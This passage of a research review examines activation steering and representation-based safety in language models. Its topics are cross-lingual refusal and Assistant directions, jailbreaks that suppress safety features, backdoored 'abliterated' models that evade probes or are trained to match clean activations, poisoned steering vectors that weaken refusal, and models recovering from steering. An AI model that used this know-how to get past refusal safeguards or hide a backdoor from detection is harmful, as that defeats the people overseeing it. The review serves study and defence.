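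The axes were generally closer to the English axis in languages with more text on the web. The mean cosine was 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. The axes also tended to be shorter in languages with less text, so the model's default answers and its role-play were closer together. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.621 despite plentiful text, and the longest axis of any language. The researchers suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may have an extra component of rule-following, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

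The floor transfers to other languages less well than the direction does. The English floor is above the average default state in all 30 other languages, and the gap is largest in languages with little text on the web. Capping with English settings would therefore edit ordinary answers most heavily in the languages the model handles least well. The study measured only where the default states lie relative to the floor and did not run capping in these languages, so the effect on ability and safety is unknown.

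Whether steering used a language's own axis or the English one affected behaviour much less than the geometry suggests. Judging by the geometry, English steering should be much weaker in Swahili, because a push of 10 along the English axis moves an activation only 3.8 along the Swahili one. In the nine-language jailbreak test, which included Swahili, steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. Steering toward the Assistant along the language's own axis produced less harmful help than English steering at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

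The part that the axes share probably produces most of the steering effect. When the researchers used a method that links directions to words, the first word it picked for the axis was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. The cosine therefore overstates the problem for steering, but the threshold is still a problem for capping. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, no human checked the translations, and another language model judged the answers, so errors in translation or judging may explain some of the differences. The main geometric trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

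Refusal may transfer better than the Assistant persona. The same paper reports that in 2025 Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, and that steering carried over from one language to another. Stein and colleagues found in 2026 that English refusal directions could increase refusals of harmful requests in other languages. But Oppong and colleagues found that the English refusal signal was weak in four African languages. These results may not conflict, because Wang's title limits the claim to "safety-aligned languages", and a refusal direction can hardly carry over to a language in which the model has barely learned to refuse.

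### Safety features held down by other features

A disguised request can also lead to a harmful answer by switching off the features that would have caused a refusal. Swain and Dutta (2026) studied this in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. About 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt.

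A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features suppress it. Suppose a safety feature fires when the activation's projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 3. A plain harmful request produces the activation (3, 4), whose projection is 5, so the feature fires. If someone presents the same request as fiction, a feature for stories might add (−1.8, −2.4) to the activation. This lowers the projection to 2, so the safety feature doesn't fire, even though the request contributes as much to the projection as before.

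Swain and Dutta examined five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each, they used about 86,000 prompts to find 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They then set each feature to zero on refused requests where it was active. Zeroing turned at least one refusal into compliance for 78% to 100% of the features, depending on the model. Zeroing the most influential feature did so in 82.5% of trials.

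Next, they had an automated attacker rewrite refused requests until the model complied, and compared the features before and after. On Qwen3-8B, one feature's activation fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while the suppression acting on it rose 3.3 times. Of the ten features they examined in that model, six became less active under greater suppression and four became more active, so the attack did not reduce the activity of every feature that refusal depends on.

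A separate intervention shows that suppressing a safety feature can cause compliance. Without changing the prompt, Swain and Dutta multiplied by eight the activity of the features that suppress a safety feature. The safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Doing the same to random active features in the same layers changed only 5% of refusals.

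The reverse experiment bears most directly on spoofing. For requests that had got past the model's safety training, the researchers set a suppressed feature back to its value on the original, refused request. The clamped feature then matched a known safe reference exactly, but the model rarely went back to refusing. Reducing the suppression rarely helped either. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features at once, which fits the earlier evidence that dormant features can take over when researchers remove active ones.

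To rank the features, they multiply three quantities:

score = (standardised drive) × (standardised suppression) × (share of refusals lost when the feature is off)

Drive measures how strongly the prompt pushes the feature to fire. The score multiplies drive, suppression and share, and is meant to be high only when all three are high. But a standardised quantity is negative when it is below average, and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. A feature with a drive of −2, a suppression of −2 and a share of 0.5 would score 2, even though its drive and suppression are both below average. The interventions are therefore better evidence than the ranking.

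Projection onto the refusal direction also barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in these tests. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The refusal direction scored 0.546 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.453 on Qwen3-8B, while a probe using the three quantities scored 0.788 and 0.719. A weaker refusal direction would be expected in Gemma-2-2B, which was a base model here, but Qwen3-8B had been post-trained.

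### Backdoors that survive the push

A direction may also detect a bad state well but be useless for changing it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the refusal direction. Whoever altered such a model could also have added a backdoor.

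Researchers built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoors across a whole model family without breaking the model. An operator could therefore move activations toward what the probe classifies as safe without disabling the backdoor.

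A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't usually know its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year, rather than arbitrary strings. They trained steering vectors to produce the harmful action without the trigger, then compared the vectors with SAE features to identify the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* likewise found that some techniques could identify a tampered model but none reliably revealed its backdoor. As *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes, someone can also train a backdoored model to match a clean model's activations, which would defeat a check that relies on the match.

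### Models that recover from steering

The output can also return to normal while the edit is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while adding the direction of an unrelated SAE feature to the activations at every generated token. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

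Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered trials. About half of those restarts improved the answer, for a success rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. A prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting raised the success rate to 14.8%. The judge counted only restarts that the model announced, so these figures exclude any unannounced recoveries.

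A restart need not mean that the model detects the edit, because reading off-topic text seems to be enough to cause one. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in that test. It is harder to explain why the steered model's answers improved about twice as much after its own restart as they did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the success rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so those features are at most part of the mechanism.

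The paper also cites Lindsey (2025), which suggests that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations. A model that can recover from harmful steering might also recover from helpful steering. For example, if a vector makes a model refuse halfway through a harmful story, the refusal could look out of place, and the model might restart and continue the story. McKenzie and colleagues raise this possibility, but in their main experiments they steered only toward irrelevant topics. At 3.8%, the effect is also too rare to be a major obstacle for most steering of the models they tested. Larger models, and models trained to check their own reasoning, may recover more often.

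### Which references are most exposed

A single projection or feature is the easiest reference to spoof, because it fixes only one number. Matching a reference is riskier when it comes from another setting, such as English text for a model that answers in Swahili, or a version of the model from before fine-tuning. It is riskier still when the vector comes from a stranger. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that someone who tampers with the texts used to compute a shared vector can make it weaken refusal while it still works as intended on harmless prompts.

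Rerouting is instead vulnerable because its loss doesn't specify where harmful activations should go. The embedding attack that broke both released models showed that some ways of producing harmful text remained. Matching a prototype constrains activations more than matching a projection does if the operator uses the full distance to the prototype, but ordinary variation can still hide a harmful difference. A method that uses two prototypes only to decide which one an activation is closer to is again checking a single number.

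Matching a reference constrains behavior most when the reference fixes the whole activation. If every activation at one layer equals the frozen copy's and the later layers are unchanged, the model's output must be the same as the copy's. RMU's random vector would offer a similar guarantee if the activation on every hazardous token matched it. Neither guarantee covers text on which the match fails. Even a perfect match with the frozen copy makes a model only as safe as the copy, and matching RMU's vector doesn't remove the hazardous facts from the weights.
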